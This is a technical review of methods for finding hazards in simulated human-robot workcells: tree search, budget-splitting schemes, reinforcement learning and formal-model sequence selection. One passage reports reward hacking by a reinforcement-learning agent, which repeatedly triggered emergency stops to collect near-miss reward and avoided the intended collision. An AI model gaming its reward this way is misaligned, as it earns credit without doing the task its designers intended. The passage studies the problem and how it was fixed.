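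Huck and colleagues count hazardous sequences, and one flaw can make many sequences hazardous. Suppose the worker forgets to wait for the cart and collides with it on the way back from storage. The first three actions are walk, pick up, walk, and there are 26 feasible ways to continue. If the collision happens during the third action, all 26 sequences count as hazardous, although an engineer would have only one defect to fix.

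This could also distort the comparison between methods. When the worker narrowly misses the cart at the expected speed, that near miss may give all 26 sequences the same nominal score, so strict priority would refine them one after another. If a faster walk causes the collision in one of them, it also does so in the others. Strict priority would then find many hazardous sequences from one flaw, while random search would spread its runs more widely. Counting distinct flaws might change which method performs better.

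Huck acknowledges in his thesis that a single cause can trigger many unsafe behaviours, and he proposes grouping similar results so that people can find the cause more easily. Grouping would also help score the methods in the 2021 cell. A simple version would cut off each sequence at its first unsafe moment and count any shortened sequences that are identical as one.

The total number of hazardous sequences is also unknown, because Huck and colleagues had no exhaustive search to compare with. The 34 sequences are about 13% of the feasible ones, but they could be nearly all of the hazardous ones or a minority. Simulating the coarse grid of 33,250 behaviours would take about 23 days at one minute per run. That is practical for a one-off benchmark, but it would still give only a lower bound on the total. Pooling the hazardous sequences from all the repeats would take less time and would show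 how many each search missed that another found.

The paper describes one cell in detail, and a second scenario is available only in the online code repository. One cell is limited evidence for ranking search methods, especially a cell where hazards are so common that random search finds a new hazardous sequence about every 17 runs. The ranking could change in a cell with better safeguards, where hazards would be rarer. Huck's later experiments with a different guided search suggest that guidance becomes more useful as hazards become rarer, which would favour the two-phase search in the cells where engineers most need help.

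Huck mentions experiments, which he does not present in the thesis, where a two-stage search that adjusts parameters by Nelder–Mead had no significant advantage over a tree search that draws them at random. The good result for strict priority may therefore be due more to choosing the right sequences than to the optimiser. Replacing Nelder–Mead with random draws, and leaving the rest of the two-phase search as it is, would test this.

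### Testing the split factor

Huck and colleagues also varied the split factor with a budget of 266 runs. They repeated each setting three times and got the best results at 0.4 and 0.6. The budget equals the number of feasible sequences, so a split factor of 1 would allow exactly one nominal run of each.

| Split factor | Nominal runs | Runs left for refinement | Full refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
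| 0.2 | 53 | 213 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 106 | 160 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 106 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 213 | 53 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 266 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.2, the search can refine half of the sequences it has explored, so the nominal scores hardly influence which ones it refines. At 0.8, it explores many sequences but can refine only about 3% of them. It makes sense that the best settings are in between.

Three repeats are too few to locate the optimum precisely. If the results varied as much as those of strict priority with 300 runs, the standard error of a difference between two settings would be about 1.3 hazardous sequences. The test can rule out a clearly bad setting, but it can't distinguish 0.4 from 0.6. The main comparison also used 0.6 on the same cell, so it does not show how well this value works elsewhere.

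### When to stop exploring

A small model explains why the best budget split is in the middle and what would move it. Each run can either try a new sequence (a nominal run) or go to refinement. The search should keep exploring as long as the next nominal run is expected to add more hazards than a refinement run.

A nominal run can find a hazard by crossing the threshold itself, or it can help find one by revealing a near miss worth refining. The second benefit disappears once the search has more near misses than it can refine within its budget.

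The following numbers are invented. The budget is 266 runs, and each refinement takes eight runs. Of the unexplored sequences, 2% are unsafe in their nominal run and 12.5% are near misses. Refining a near miss exposes a hazard 50% of the time, compared with 5% for any other sequence.

Early in the search there are few near misses, so some refinements would go to unpromising sequences. A nominal run then adds 0.02 hazards directly. It also has a one-in-eight chance of replacing an unpromising candidate with a near miss, which raises the chance of success from 5% to 50% and adds another 0.056 hazards on average, for a total of about 0.076. A refinement run on an unpromising sequence adds only 0.05 / 8, or about 0.006, so exploring is much better.

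After 133 nominal runs, the search has found 16 or 17 near misses, and refining them would take all 133 remaining runs. The search should now switch to refinement. Any further near miss would go unrefined, so another nominal run would add only the 0.02 hazards it is expected to expose directly, while a refinement run on a near miss is expected to expose 0.5 / 8, or about 0.063.

In this example, split factors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 give about 5.4, 9.1, 9.8, 7.6 and 5.3 hazards, with a maximum of 11.0 at 0.5. The best split is in the middle, as in the published test, but the example uses invented numbers and does not confirm that the real cell works this way.

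If a is the share of near misses, c the number of runs per refinement and B the budget, the switch should come after n nominal runs, where

a × n = (B − n) / c, and therefore n = B / (1 + a × c).

The left side of the first equation is the number of near misses found, and the right side is the number of refinements the remaining runs allow. With a = 1/8 and c = 8, the best split factor is 1/2. It rises to 0.83 if only one sequence in 40 is a near miss, because near misses then take longer to find. If instead the cap doubles to 16 runs, it falls to 1/3, because each near miss uses more of the budget.

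The formula applies only if refining near misses yields more hazards per run than exploring. If 10% of nominal runs were unsafe, each nominal run would add 0.1 hazards on average, more than the 0.063 from refinement. The search should then run every sequence once before it refines anything. The formula also treats all unexplored sequences as equally promising. If hazards become rarer further from the expected behaviour, the search should stop exploring sooner.

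An engineer cannot know these rates before the search, and a split factor that works well in one cell may be poor in another. But the engineer can count near misses as they appear. With a budget of 300 runs and a cap of eight refinement runs per near miss, suppose the search has found 25 near misses after 100 nominal runs. Refining them would take 25 × 8 = 200 runs, which is the entire remaining budget, so the search should now switch to refinement. The engineer still has to define a near miss, for instance as a nominal score above 0.9, and the rule assumes that such sequences are the ones worth refining.

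### Dividing the budget during the search

More flexible methods use each result to choose which simulations to run next. Most come from optimisation and machine learning, where each trial also takes a lot of time or computing power.

**Explore-then-commit**, the simplest approach, tries several candidates for a while and then spends the rest of the budget on the most promising. The two-phase search is a version of this, but it commits to a queue of sequences instead of a single candidate. In *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms*, György and Kocsis (2014) used a version that spends half of the budget on 100 local searches in turn and the other half on the one with the best result so far. (A local search improves a starting point step by step, as Nelder–Mead does.) The approach assumes that the candidate that is ahead when exploration ends also has the most potential,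 so it abandons any sequence that starts badly but would have improved later.

**Successive halving** makes the cut in several stages. It gives every candidate an equal number of trials, discards the worse half, and repeats this with the rest until one candidate remains (*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, 2015). Each round gets about the same share of the budget, so each survivor gets more trials than in the round before. The standard use is tuning hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training a learning program. According to *Hyperband* (2016), successive halving may need a substantially smaller budget than an equal division among all candidates.

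The standard version fits the robot cell badly. With 266 sequences, it would need nine rounds. The first round requires 266 runs, one per sequence, so all nine would need at least 9 × 266 = 2,394 runs. A budget of 500 runs is enough for 64 sequences in six rounds, and the winner would receive 79 runs, most of them used to make one known hazard worse. To find many hazardous sequences, the search would have to remove each one when it reaches the threshold and stop halving well before only one is left.

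One possible adaptation divides up the 234 runs left after the 266 nominal runs. The 40 best sequences get four runs each, enough for the first simplex. Of those still below the threshold, the 18 that look most promising then get four more runs each. This takes 232 runs and refines 40 sequences at least partly, whereas full refinements would cover 29.

Dropping sequences early helps only if poor scores in the first four runs make poor scores in the next four more likely. Suppose every run on an unfinished sequence had the same 10% chance of exposing a hazard, regardless of earlier results. Then 234 runs would expose about 23 hazards however the search divided them, as long as it didn't run out of sequences. Early scores may be a poor guide to later ones where the risk score is flat or when only a narrow range of speeds is dangerous.

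Successive halving still leaves open how many candidates to start with. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes this as the method's main concern, because more candidates mean fewer trials for each. This is another form of the split-factor problem. Hyperband runs successive halving several times with different numbers of candidates, and *Iterative Deepening Hyperband* (2023) explains that each pass gets the same budget. This protects against a bad choice, but leaves few runs for each pass when the total is small. With a budget of 500 runs, five passes would get only 100 each, fewer than it takes to run every feasible sequence once.

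**Multi-start local search.** György and Kocsis developed a method called MetaMax that keeps many local searches open and decides in each round which of them may take another step. It never has to discard a search for good. For each one, it adds a bonus to the best score so far:

best score + c × h(n).

Here n is the number of runs the local search has had, and h(n) is a function that shrinks towards zero as n grows. A search with few runs gets a large bonus because it may still improve a lot. The right size of the bonus, c, is unknown, so MetaMax advances every search that ranks first for at least one positive value of c. If several of the selected searches have had the same number of runs, it keeps one of them at random.

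The next table applies this to four invented action sequences, with h(n) = 0.8ⁿ.

| Sequence | Best score | Runs so far | Estimate with c = 0.5 | With c = 1.4 | With c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 8 | **1.58** | 1.73 | 1.84 |
| B | 1.2 | 4 | 1.40 | **1.77** | 2.02 |
| C | 0.9 | 4 | 1.10 | 1.47 | 1.72 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.72 | **2.20** |

A, B and D each get another run. C does not, because B has had the same number of runs and a better score, so no value of c can put C ahead. Under the fixed cap of eight, A would stop at 1.5, however close it was to the threshold. MetaMax lets A continue while also giving more runs to D, which has barely been tested.

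György and Kocsis proved that, in the long run, the full version of MetaMax needs at most quadratically more evaluations than a local search that starts in the right region. Their bound is weak for small budgets. After 500 evaluations, it guarantees only that the leading local search has received at least 16 of them. They acknowledge that explore-then-commit methods have the same theoretical guarantees, so the evidence for preferring MetaMax comes from their experiments. In those, MetaMax did better than the explore-then-commit versions every time, and the number of extra evaluations it needed grew only logarithmically.

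Those experiments used artificial test functions, neural network tuning and a clustering task. The first two used SPSA, a local search that estimates a slope from pairs of randomly shifted points. Nelder–Mead may behave differently. Its first simplex alone takes four runs, so a robot version would probably have to allocate runs in small blocks.

MetaMax also assumes that h(n) describes reasonably well how fast local searches improve. György and Kocsis choose h partly by heuristic reasoning and leave the best choice to future work. Jumps in the risk score are less of a problem because the MetaMax results extend to functions with a finite number of continuous pieces. A bigger difference is that MetaMax looks for one highest value. A hazard search would again have to remove each sequence that reaches the threshold, and the proofs do not cover that change.

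When the scores are a poor guide to which starts are promising, a schedule that ignores them may be safer. György and Kocsis include one in their comparison, based on earlier work by Luby and colleagues. Of the first 15 local searches, eight get one run each, four get two runs, two get four runs and one gets eight runs. With three parameters, though, 12 of these 15 searches would end before Nelder–Mead had completed its first simplex, so they would amount to random sampling.

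These studies tested the methods on optimisation and learning problems, so their value for robot cells is uncertain. Huck's thesis contains the closest proposal for robots, an optional search of sequences that a formal model has already selected. The search would simulate each sequence once, then give more of the remaining runs to those with a high initial risk. Huck does not report testing it. Like strict priority, it depends on the nominal score, so it would also neglect hazards that appear only at unusual walking speeds. To correct this, the search would have to update its priorities with the scores from refinement as well.

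## Tree search and reinforcement learning with the same kind of risk score

The two-phase search treats each action sequence as a separate candidate, and the engineer has to choose the split factor before the first run. Other methods build the sequence one step at a time. After each run, the program updates its estimate of which steps lead towards danger, so a high risk score for one sequence makes the search favour others that begin the same way. Huck's thesis covers two such methods, a tree search on six robot cells and reinforcement learning on a mobile robot.

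### Adaptive stress testing in aviation

The tree search comes from adaptive stress testing, a method first used on aircraft collision avoidance. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Their program controlled how the simulated pilots flew when not following a warning, and searched for behaviour that would bring two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

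Some failures are always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, for example, and no safety system could prevent the crash. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the *most likely* path to a failure. Their program receives three kinds of reward:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it does not
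- the logarithm of the step's probability at every earlier step.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the third part penalises likely paths less. Ten steps with a probability of one half each incur a penalty of 6.9 points. If one of those steps is instead a manoeuvre with a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty rises to 10.8.

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so they let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier situation by replaying them. This method also suits robot cells that contain compiled third-party software.

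A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, found a near collision in 18. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first warning, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In the other 82 encounters, a near collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it. The 18% is not a failure rate for real flights, because the starting positions came from a model of encounters that were likely to end in a near collision.

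Researchers later used the method on other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a predicted turn that continued about three nautical miles past its intended end. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently.

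In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) applied the method to robot cells, replacing the pilots' manoeuvres with a simulated worker's movements. They removed the reward for likely steps because they wanted to find hazards regardless of probability. The search therefore does not favour an ordinary reach over a contortion, whereas the two-phase search at least starts with the sequences closest to the expected one.

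### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search stores its results in a tree. The root is the state in which every run starts, each branch is a movement by the worker, and each node is the situation after the movements that lead to it. A run has four stages:

1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root and follows branches it has already tried, using a rule that balances good results against lack of testing.
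2. **Expansion.** At some point it tries a new movement and adds a node for the result.
3. **Random completion.** From there, it picks movements at random until the worker reaches an unsafe state or the sequence has its full length.
4. **Passing back.** The program adds the result to the record of every node on the path through the tree, so each node has an average over all the runs that went through it.

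The first run is almost entirely random because the tree is empty. As the tree grows, earlier results guide more of each sequence. The program does not need a description of the robot's state, because the list of movements identifies each node. This works only if the same movements always lead to the same situation.

In the selection stage, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

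average score + c × √(ln N / n).

N is the number of runs that have reached the current node, n is the number of those runs that then took this branch, and c is a constant the user chooses. The second term is a bonus for branches with few runs. In the following invented example, 30 runs have reached a node with three branches.

| Movement | Average score | Runs so far | Value with c = 0.5 | Value with c = 1 |
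|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 20 | **1.11** | 1.31 |
| B | 0.7 | 8 | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| C | 0.4 | 2 | 1.05 | **1.70** |

With c = 0.5, the program chooses A, the most dangerous movement so far. If A's average stayed at 0.9, C would overtake A after ten more runs, because A's bonus shrinks while C's slowly grows. With c = 1, the program tries C immediately.

A second rule determines when the search adds a new movement. The simplest form of tree search tries every movement at a node once before repeating any. With 36 possible movements and 320 runs, each first movement would get about nine runs. That is too few to try all 36 second movements even once, so the search would have almost no guidance beyond the first step.

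Lee and colleagues therefore use progressive widening, which limits the number of movements at a node to about k × N^α, where k and α are constants. Huck's team used the same program. With the aircraft settings (k = 0.5 and α = 0.85), a node would have four branches after ten runs, 26 after 100 and all 36 after about 150. This lets the search go further along the promising branches before it has tried every alternative.

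### No fixed point for switching

The two-phase search switches from exploration to refinement only once, whereas tree search chooses between them at every node in every run. Tree search can therefore follow up a dangerous first movement as soon as early runs reveal it, and return to a less-tested alternative if later results are disappointing, neither of which is possible with a fixed split factor.

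The user still has to choose c, k and α, and a good value of c depends on the size of the scores. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. A bonus that large would make the search try all branches about equally often if scores ranged from 0 to 2, but it has a much more moderate effect with penalties of up to 100 points. The split factor is easier to understand because its meaning does not depend on the scores.

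Passing back averages can also make the search miss rare hazards. Suppose one movement leads to a serious collision in one run out of 50 and is harmless in the rest, while another leads to a mild near miss every time. The second may have the higher average, although only the first can reveal the serious collision. The first movement's average rises only if the search selects it often enough to find the collision and then repeats the steps that led to it.

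### Six robot cells with one flaw each

In a small 2020 trial, Huck and colleagues introduced three safety flaws, one at a time, into a simulated cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. They tested each search method ten times on each flaw, with 200 runs per test. Random search found the hazard in 14 of 30 tests, while two versions of tree search found it in 28 and 29.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, followed this with tests in six different robot cells. To keep the hazards from being too easy to find, people who had not worked on the search method designed the cells. The worker could combine six walking movements with six upper-body positions, giving 36 combinations. A sequence had up to eight steps, so there were 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences. The researchers tested tree search and random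 search ten times each per cell, with a limit of 320 runs per test.

The worker had no separate arm movements. Instead, the program checked at each moment whether the worker's arms could reach the robot and, if so, treated this as contact. A run counted as unsafe if the estimated force exceeded the limit for the body region.

| Cell and seeded flaw | Random search: average runs to first discovery | Tests that missed the hazard | Tree search: average runs to first discovery | Tests that missed the hazard |
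|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor mat covers the front of the cell but not the sides | 203.4 | 4 | 131.6 | 1 |
| Two robots have separate scanner zones, and a worker in one zone can reach the other robot | 174.3 | 2 | 69.4 | 0 |
| Reduced speed is safe for arms and upper body but not for the head | 115.8 | 1 | 83.1 | 0 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the part the robot is carrying | 71.1 | 0 | 24.6 | 0 |
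| Feed opening in a barrier is too close to the robot's path | 37.4 | 0 | 16.3 | 0 |
| Robot stops too slowly after a worker passes the light curtain | 28.5 | 0 | 14.9 | 0 |

Random search missed the hazard in seven of 60 tests and tree search in one. If both methods were equally likely to miss, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, so the misses alone are not conclusive.

Tree search was faster on average in all six cells, but the results varied a lot between repeats. Huck and colleagues call the improvement significant in every cell, but their published standard deviations put the difference at more than twice its standard error in only two, the cell with two robots and the cell with the heavy part. If neither method were better, one of them would be faster in all six cells only about 3% of the time. Guidance therefore probably helps, but how much it helps in any one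 cell is uncertain.

The averages also combine speed and reliability, because Huck counts a missed hazard as 320 runs. In the sensor-mat cell, this explains most of the gap. The six random searches that found the hazard needed about 126 runs on average, and the nine successful tree searches needed about 111. The main advantage of tree search in that cell was that it missed the hazard less often. In the cell with two robots, it was also much faster when both methods succeeded, at 69 runs against 138. (The thesis gives 12.8 runs for tree search in the feed-opening cell, but in the 2021 paper that number is the standard deviation.)

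These tests cover much shorter behaviour than the example with the driverless cart. A full sequence has eight steps of 0.2 seconds each and lasts 1.6 seconds. At the simulated walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the worker can cover at most about 2.6 metres, so the hazard has to be close to the starting point, which the engineer chooses. Finding a case where a worker forgets to wait and meets a vehicle half a minute later would require longer steps or many more of them.

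Each test also stopped at the first hazard, so the results are hard to compare with those of the two-phase search, which finds as many hazardous sequences as it can. To find several hazards, an engineer would have to fix the first and start again, as Huck's team suggested in 2020.

### The collision on the wrong side

Tree search missed a hazard only once, in the sensor-mat cell. Huck replayed the search with the same random seed and found that it had settled on the weak collision with the slow part of the arm on the right. It never found the dangerous collision with the fast part on the left.

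The reward helps to explain how this could happen. A run that reached an unsafe state earned a fixed bonus. Any other run received a penalty of 1 divided by its highest danger level:

- With contact, the danger level was the estimated force divided by the permitted force.
- Within 1.5 metres but without contact, it was the force ratio that a collision would have produced, multiplied by exp(−d) and capped at 1.
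- Further away, or behind a complete barrier, it was 0.01.

A harmless run far from the robot therefore scored −100, while a contact at 80% of the permitted force scored −1.25. Suppose half of the runs on the right end in such a contact and the others stay far from the robot, giving an average of about −51. On the left, suppose only one run in five gets close to the fast arm and scores −1, while the other four score −100 each, giving an average of about −80. The search would favour the right, and as it repeated the successful movements there, the average on that side would improve further. These invented rates show how a search can favour a weak collision that is easy to reach.

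The risk score in the two-phase search could make this problem worse. It would give 1.8 to a contact on the right at 80% of the limit, but only 0.74 to a near miss on the left at 0.3 metres, even if the arm there could injure the worker. In the six-cell experiment, the near miss would have scored slightly better than the contact, because the danger level accounts for how hard the nearby arm would hit. The search therefore had a useful signal on the left but did not follow it far enough.

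This problem can affect any search guided by risk. A permissible collision may be one small change away from a dangerous one, or it may be one that no small change would make worse, and the score is the same in both cases. A search that works by improving on its best result can use all its runs on the second kind and record many collisions but no hazard.

A larger budget is a slow remedy. If a branch gets no further runs, its bonus grows only with the square root of ln N. Raising the number of runs from 320 to 3,200 increases that factor by just 18%. (The 2021 paper prints the formula without the logarithm, but the program came from Lee and colleagues, whose formula includes it.)

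Starting again with a different random seed is more promising, since nine of the ten tree searches in this cell found the hazard. Switching to unguided random search would be a poor solution because, although it cannot settle on a weak collision, it missed this hazard in four of ten tests. A simpler precaution is to report the strongest permissible collisions as well as the unsafe ones, because an engineer who saw a worker reach around the mat on the right would probably check the left.

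The two-phase search caps the number of runs per sequence, which gives some protection, but many sequences with the same weak collision could still fill the front of the queue.

### Training a worker to collide with a mobile robot

Tree search suits a short list of movements. For a worker who can walk at any speed in any direction, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act in each situation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, they tested a mobile robot that carries parts across a factory floor. Ceiling cameras track the worker, and the robot's controller predicts where the worker will go and plans a path around them. As a backup, laser scanners stop the robot if something comes too close. The researchers connected the real control code to the simulator.

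At each step, the simulated worker chose a walking speed of up to 1.5 m/s and a turning rate of up to 90 degrees per second in either direction. The researchers trained the worker with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that gradually makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Every collision counted as unsafe unless the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

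The risk score had the same general form as in the robot cells. Without contact, it was exp(−d) while the robot was moving and zero otherwise. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds of the worker and the robot. The team compared two ways of turning this score into a reward:

- **Accumulated reward:** The worker received the current risk score at every step, so the scores added up over the run.
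- **Maximum reward:** The worker received nothing until the end of the run, and then only the highest score reached.

### Near-collisions as a source of reward

With accumulated reward, the worker often learned to avoid the collision the researchers wanted to find. It walked in front of the robot until the scanner triggered an emergency stop, then stepped out of the scanner's range so that the robot would start again. It repeated this until time ran out. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the program earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended.

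A collision earns far more reward than a single near miss, but it ends the run. Suppose the worker receives a reward ten times a second. A full 30-second run then has 300 rewards, so an average risk score of 0.5 adds up to 150 points. A collision with worker and robot both at half their top speed earns 125. Repeated near-collisions would therefore earn a higher total, at least if later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

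In some cases, this behaviour halted the simulation completely. Huck and colleagues had to add a rule that ended a run if the worker stayed in the scanner zone too long without causing a collision, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. With maximum reward, they found no cases of reward hacking, since no series of near misses can score more than 1. Average computing time for a test also fell by 19% to 61%, depending on the situation.

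The result supports scoring runs in the two-phase search by their maximum. The 2020 trial had also rewarded danger at every step, but its runs lasted only 1.6 seconds, which left little time for repeated near misses. The six-cell experiment had already dropped these intermediate rewards.

Maximum reward can make learning harder, because the program gets a score only at the end of the run and has to infer which actions led to it, but in this study the benefit outweighed this drawback.

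### Many more collisions, few new kinds

The researchers tested three starting positions (crossing paths, head-on and overtaking) and three scanner settings (none, a radius of 1.25 metres and a radius of 2 metres). They tested each combination three times with each of the two rewards and three times with random search, making 81 tests of 20,000 runs each. To make the comparison fairer, they kept the random worker from walking into walls and other fixed obstacles.

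The trained worker caused more collisions than the random one in 24 of 27 comparisons with maximum reward, and in 19 of 27 with accumulated reward. The paper calls these 27 configurations, but that number includes the choice of algorithm, so the comparisons are presumably the nine combinations repeated three times each.

More collisions do not necessarily mean more hazards, so the team sorted the collisions into nine types (eight without a scanner), using criteria such as direction, speed and whether the scanner had triggered. The next table shows how many types each method found.

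| Situation | Maximum reward | Accumulated reward | Random search | Possible types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, no scanner | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Crossing, 1.25 m | 6 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Crossing, 2 m | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Head-on, no scanner | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Head-on, 1.25 m | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Head-on, 2 m | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Overtaking, no scanner | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Overtaking, 1.25 m | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
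| Overtaking, 2 m | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Across the nine situations, maximum reward found a total of 62 of the 78 possible types, accumulated reward 61 and random search 59. This is a small gain for an engineer who wants to know what can go wrong. In the overtaking test with the large scanner field, maximum reward found two fewer types than random search, as one would expect if training concentrates on a few successful collisions.

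Huck and colleagues argue that finding more collisions of each type makes detection more reliable. This is plausible with a smaller budget, where random search might miss a type that it finds only a few times in 20,000 runs, but the study did not test it. Its budget was more than 60 times that of the six-cell experiment, and a test with maximum reward took about 34 hours on average. The results therefore do not show that reinforcement learning would be useful with only a few hundred runs.

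The trained worker found flaws that an engineer could fix. In one case, it waited for the robot to pass and then stepped into a gap between the front and rear scanner fields, where the robot could not detect it in time. But the study covers only one robot and controller, and it does not claim that the findings hold generally.

They suggest rewarding the worker for collisions that differ from earlier ones, an idea from autonomous vehicle testing. This might also have helped in the sensor-mat cell, because the weak collision on the right would have earned less reward each time the search repeated it.

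## Choosing sequences with a formal model before simulating

Tree search and reinforcement learning have to run simulations to find out which actions are dangerous. An engineer knows some of this beforehand, for instance that an arm can hit a worker only if it is running while the worker reaches into its workspace. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) puts this kind of knowledge into a small formal model. A program lists every action sequence that could end in a collision according to the model, and every simulation run tests one of those sequences.

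The simulator is still needed because formal models represent cell layouts, collision forces and stopping times poorly, as Huck and colleagues pointed out in their paper on the six robot cells.

### A workstation as three automata

In the main example, a worker fetches a part from a storage table, puts it in front of a robot, walks back to the centre of the cell and starts the robot at a control panel. Later the worker stops the robot and takes the part back to the table. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the robot and triggers a safety stop when the worker comes close. The panel also has an override button, which starts the robot with this safety stop disabled so that the worker can watch from nearby.

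Huck and colleagues describe the cell with three extended finite automata (state machines with variables). A transition can change the variables and can have a guard, which is a condition the variables must meet for the transition to occur.

- **The worker** has ten possible actions, such as walking to the table, putting the part down or pressing a button. Variables record where the part is, whether the worker is in the scanner zone and whether they are reaching into the robot's workspace. One guard allows the worker to put a part down only when holding it.
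- **The robot** is idle, running normally or running in override mode. The buttons appear in both automata, so pressing one changes the robot's state as well. The safety stop is possible only if the robot is running normally and the worker is in the scanner zone.
- **The safety rule** has a safe and an unsafe state. It can switch to unsafe whenever the robot is running and the worker is reaching into its workspace.

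The automata do not model contact forces, so their safety rule counts every possible contact as a collision, however light. This makes it stricter than the simulator's rule.

The automata also leave out time. When the worker enters the scanner zone, the safety stop becomes possible, but the model does not specify when it happens. The robot may stop before or after the worker reaches in. The program has to consider both orders, so the engineer does not have to estimate durations at this stage.

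### Supervisor synthesis with danger as the goal

The program finds the dangerous sequences by supervisor synthesis, a technique from control theory that engineers normally use to design safe controllers. They mark the states that the system should be able to reach, such as a finished product, and the algorithm repeatedly deletes states from which no marked state is reachable, until there are none left to delete. The resulting supervisor permits all behaviour that can still lead to a marked state.

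Huck and colleagues reverse the supervisor's purpose by marking the unsafe state, so that it contains all the behaviour that can lead to a collision in the model. Model checkers, the more common tools for this kind of analysis, typically return one example of a violation. The engineer has to inspect it, correct the model or the cell, and run the tool again, which would take a long time if many of the examples were harmless.

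In this workstation, the deletion step removes nothing. Whatever has happened so far, the worker can still put the part back in storage, start the robot and then carry the part to it, so a collision always remains possible. The paper reports 90 states and 182 transitions for the supervisor, and Huck's thesis reports the same numbers for the combined model, which is consistent with nothing being removed. The selection must therefore come from listing only the sequences that reach the unsafe state within a fixed number of actions. Synthesis would remove more in a cell where some steps are irreversible and a finished job leaves no way to cause a collision.

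The paper sets this limit at ten events and obtains 22 sequences. Counting the sequences of exactly ten worker actions in the published automata also gives 22, out of 4,328 possible at that length. The thesis compares the 22 with 17,441 feasible sequences, but that is the number for eleven actions. When both counts are for ten actions, the model shortens the list by a factor of about 200, rather than the factor of about 800 calculated from the thesis figures.

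The limit also excludes an obvious mistake. In all 22 sequences, the worker starts the robot too early and then brings the part. A worker could also follow the normal workflow, start the robot and then reach in for the part without stopping it first. The shortest version of this takes twelve actions, so a list that ends at ten cannot include it. (The thesis gives the limit as twelve, but the automata would then produce well over 22 sequences.)

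### From the automaton to a simulated run

One of the dangerous sequences uses the override button:

| Worker's action | Where the part is | Worker's position | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the override button | Storage | Centre | Running, safety stop disabled |
| Withdraw the hand | Storage | Centre | Running |
| Walk to the table | Storage | Table | Running |
| Pick up the part | Worker's hands | Table | Running |
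| Withdraw the hands | Worker's hands | Table | Running |
| Walk back | Worker's hands | Centre | Running |
| Walk to the robot | Worker's hands | Scanner zone | Running |
| Put the part down | Robot | Reaching into the workspace | Running, so a collision is possible |

If the worker presses the normal start button instead, the safety stop becomes possible at the seventh action. The model still includes this sequence because it allows the worker to put the part down before the robot has stopped. Whether that can happen in the cell depends on the robot's stopping time and the worker's walking speed, which only the simulator includes.

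The program passes only the worker's actions to the simulator. Huck and colleagues illustrate why with a sequence in which the worker activates the robot, the worker approaches it, the robot stops, and the worker enters the workspace. If the simulator carried out these four events in order, the robot would always stop before the worker enters, and the simulation could never reveal a slow stop. The program therefore deletes "robot stops" from the sequence. The simulated scanner and brakes then determine when the robot stops, which may be too late.

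Each run then gets the usual risk score, and contact above 70% of the permitted force counts as unsafe. The selected sequences share the budget equally. With 500 runs, each of the 22 sequences gets 22 runs, so the search can also vary the behaviour parameters.

Huck tested two ways of choosing these parameters. One draws them at random. The other first tries every combination of the parameters' highest and lowest permitted values, then draws random values. It begins with the highest values because fast movements leave the safeguards less time to react. Three parameters have 2³ = 8 such combinations, so 22 runs cover all of them and leave 14 for random values. With fewer than eight runs per sequence, the search tries only extreme values and would miss a collision that happens only at a medium walking speed, for example because the worker and a moving robot have to arrive at the same moment.

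### The experiment

Huck and colleagues tested the method on this workstation and on a second one where a worker and a robot assemble a gearbox. The worker inserts a bearing into the housing and presses a button, and the robot lowers a gearwheel into the housing. Meanwhile, the worker fits another bearing into the cover and then mounts the cover.

Both cells had seeded flaws. In the first, the robot stopped too slowly after the scanner detected the worker, and the override button disabled the safety stop. The researchers concede that a real cell is unlikely to have such a button. The second cell's only safeguard was a limit on the robot's speed, so the gearwheel could crush the worker's hand or the robot's elbow joint could hit the worker's head. Huck's thesis adds a third cell, the gearbox station, where the light curtain stops the robot too slowly.

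The team compared the two-layer method with random sampling and tree search, using 500 runs per test and ten repeats. Synthesis took at most one second, while 500 simulation runs took about 30 minutes, so the comparison excludes synthesis time.

The two-layer method found significantly more hazardous sequences than either alternative search in all three cells. The version that started with extreme parameters did slightly better than the one that drew them at random, but both beat the alternatives, so most of the advantage came from choosing the right sequences.

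In the first cell, about one in 200 feasible ten-action sequences is known to be hazardous, so 500 random draws would include only two or three. The two-layer method starts with 22 candidates, all of which the simulator confirmed to be hazardous.

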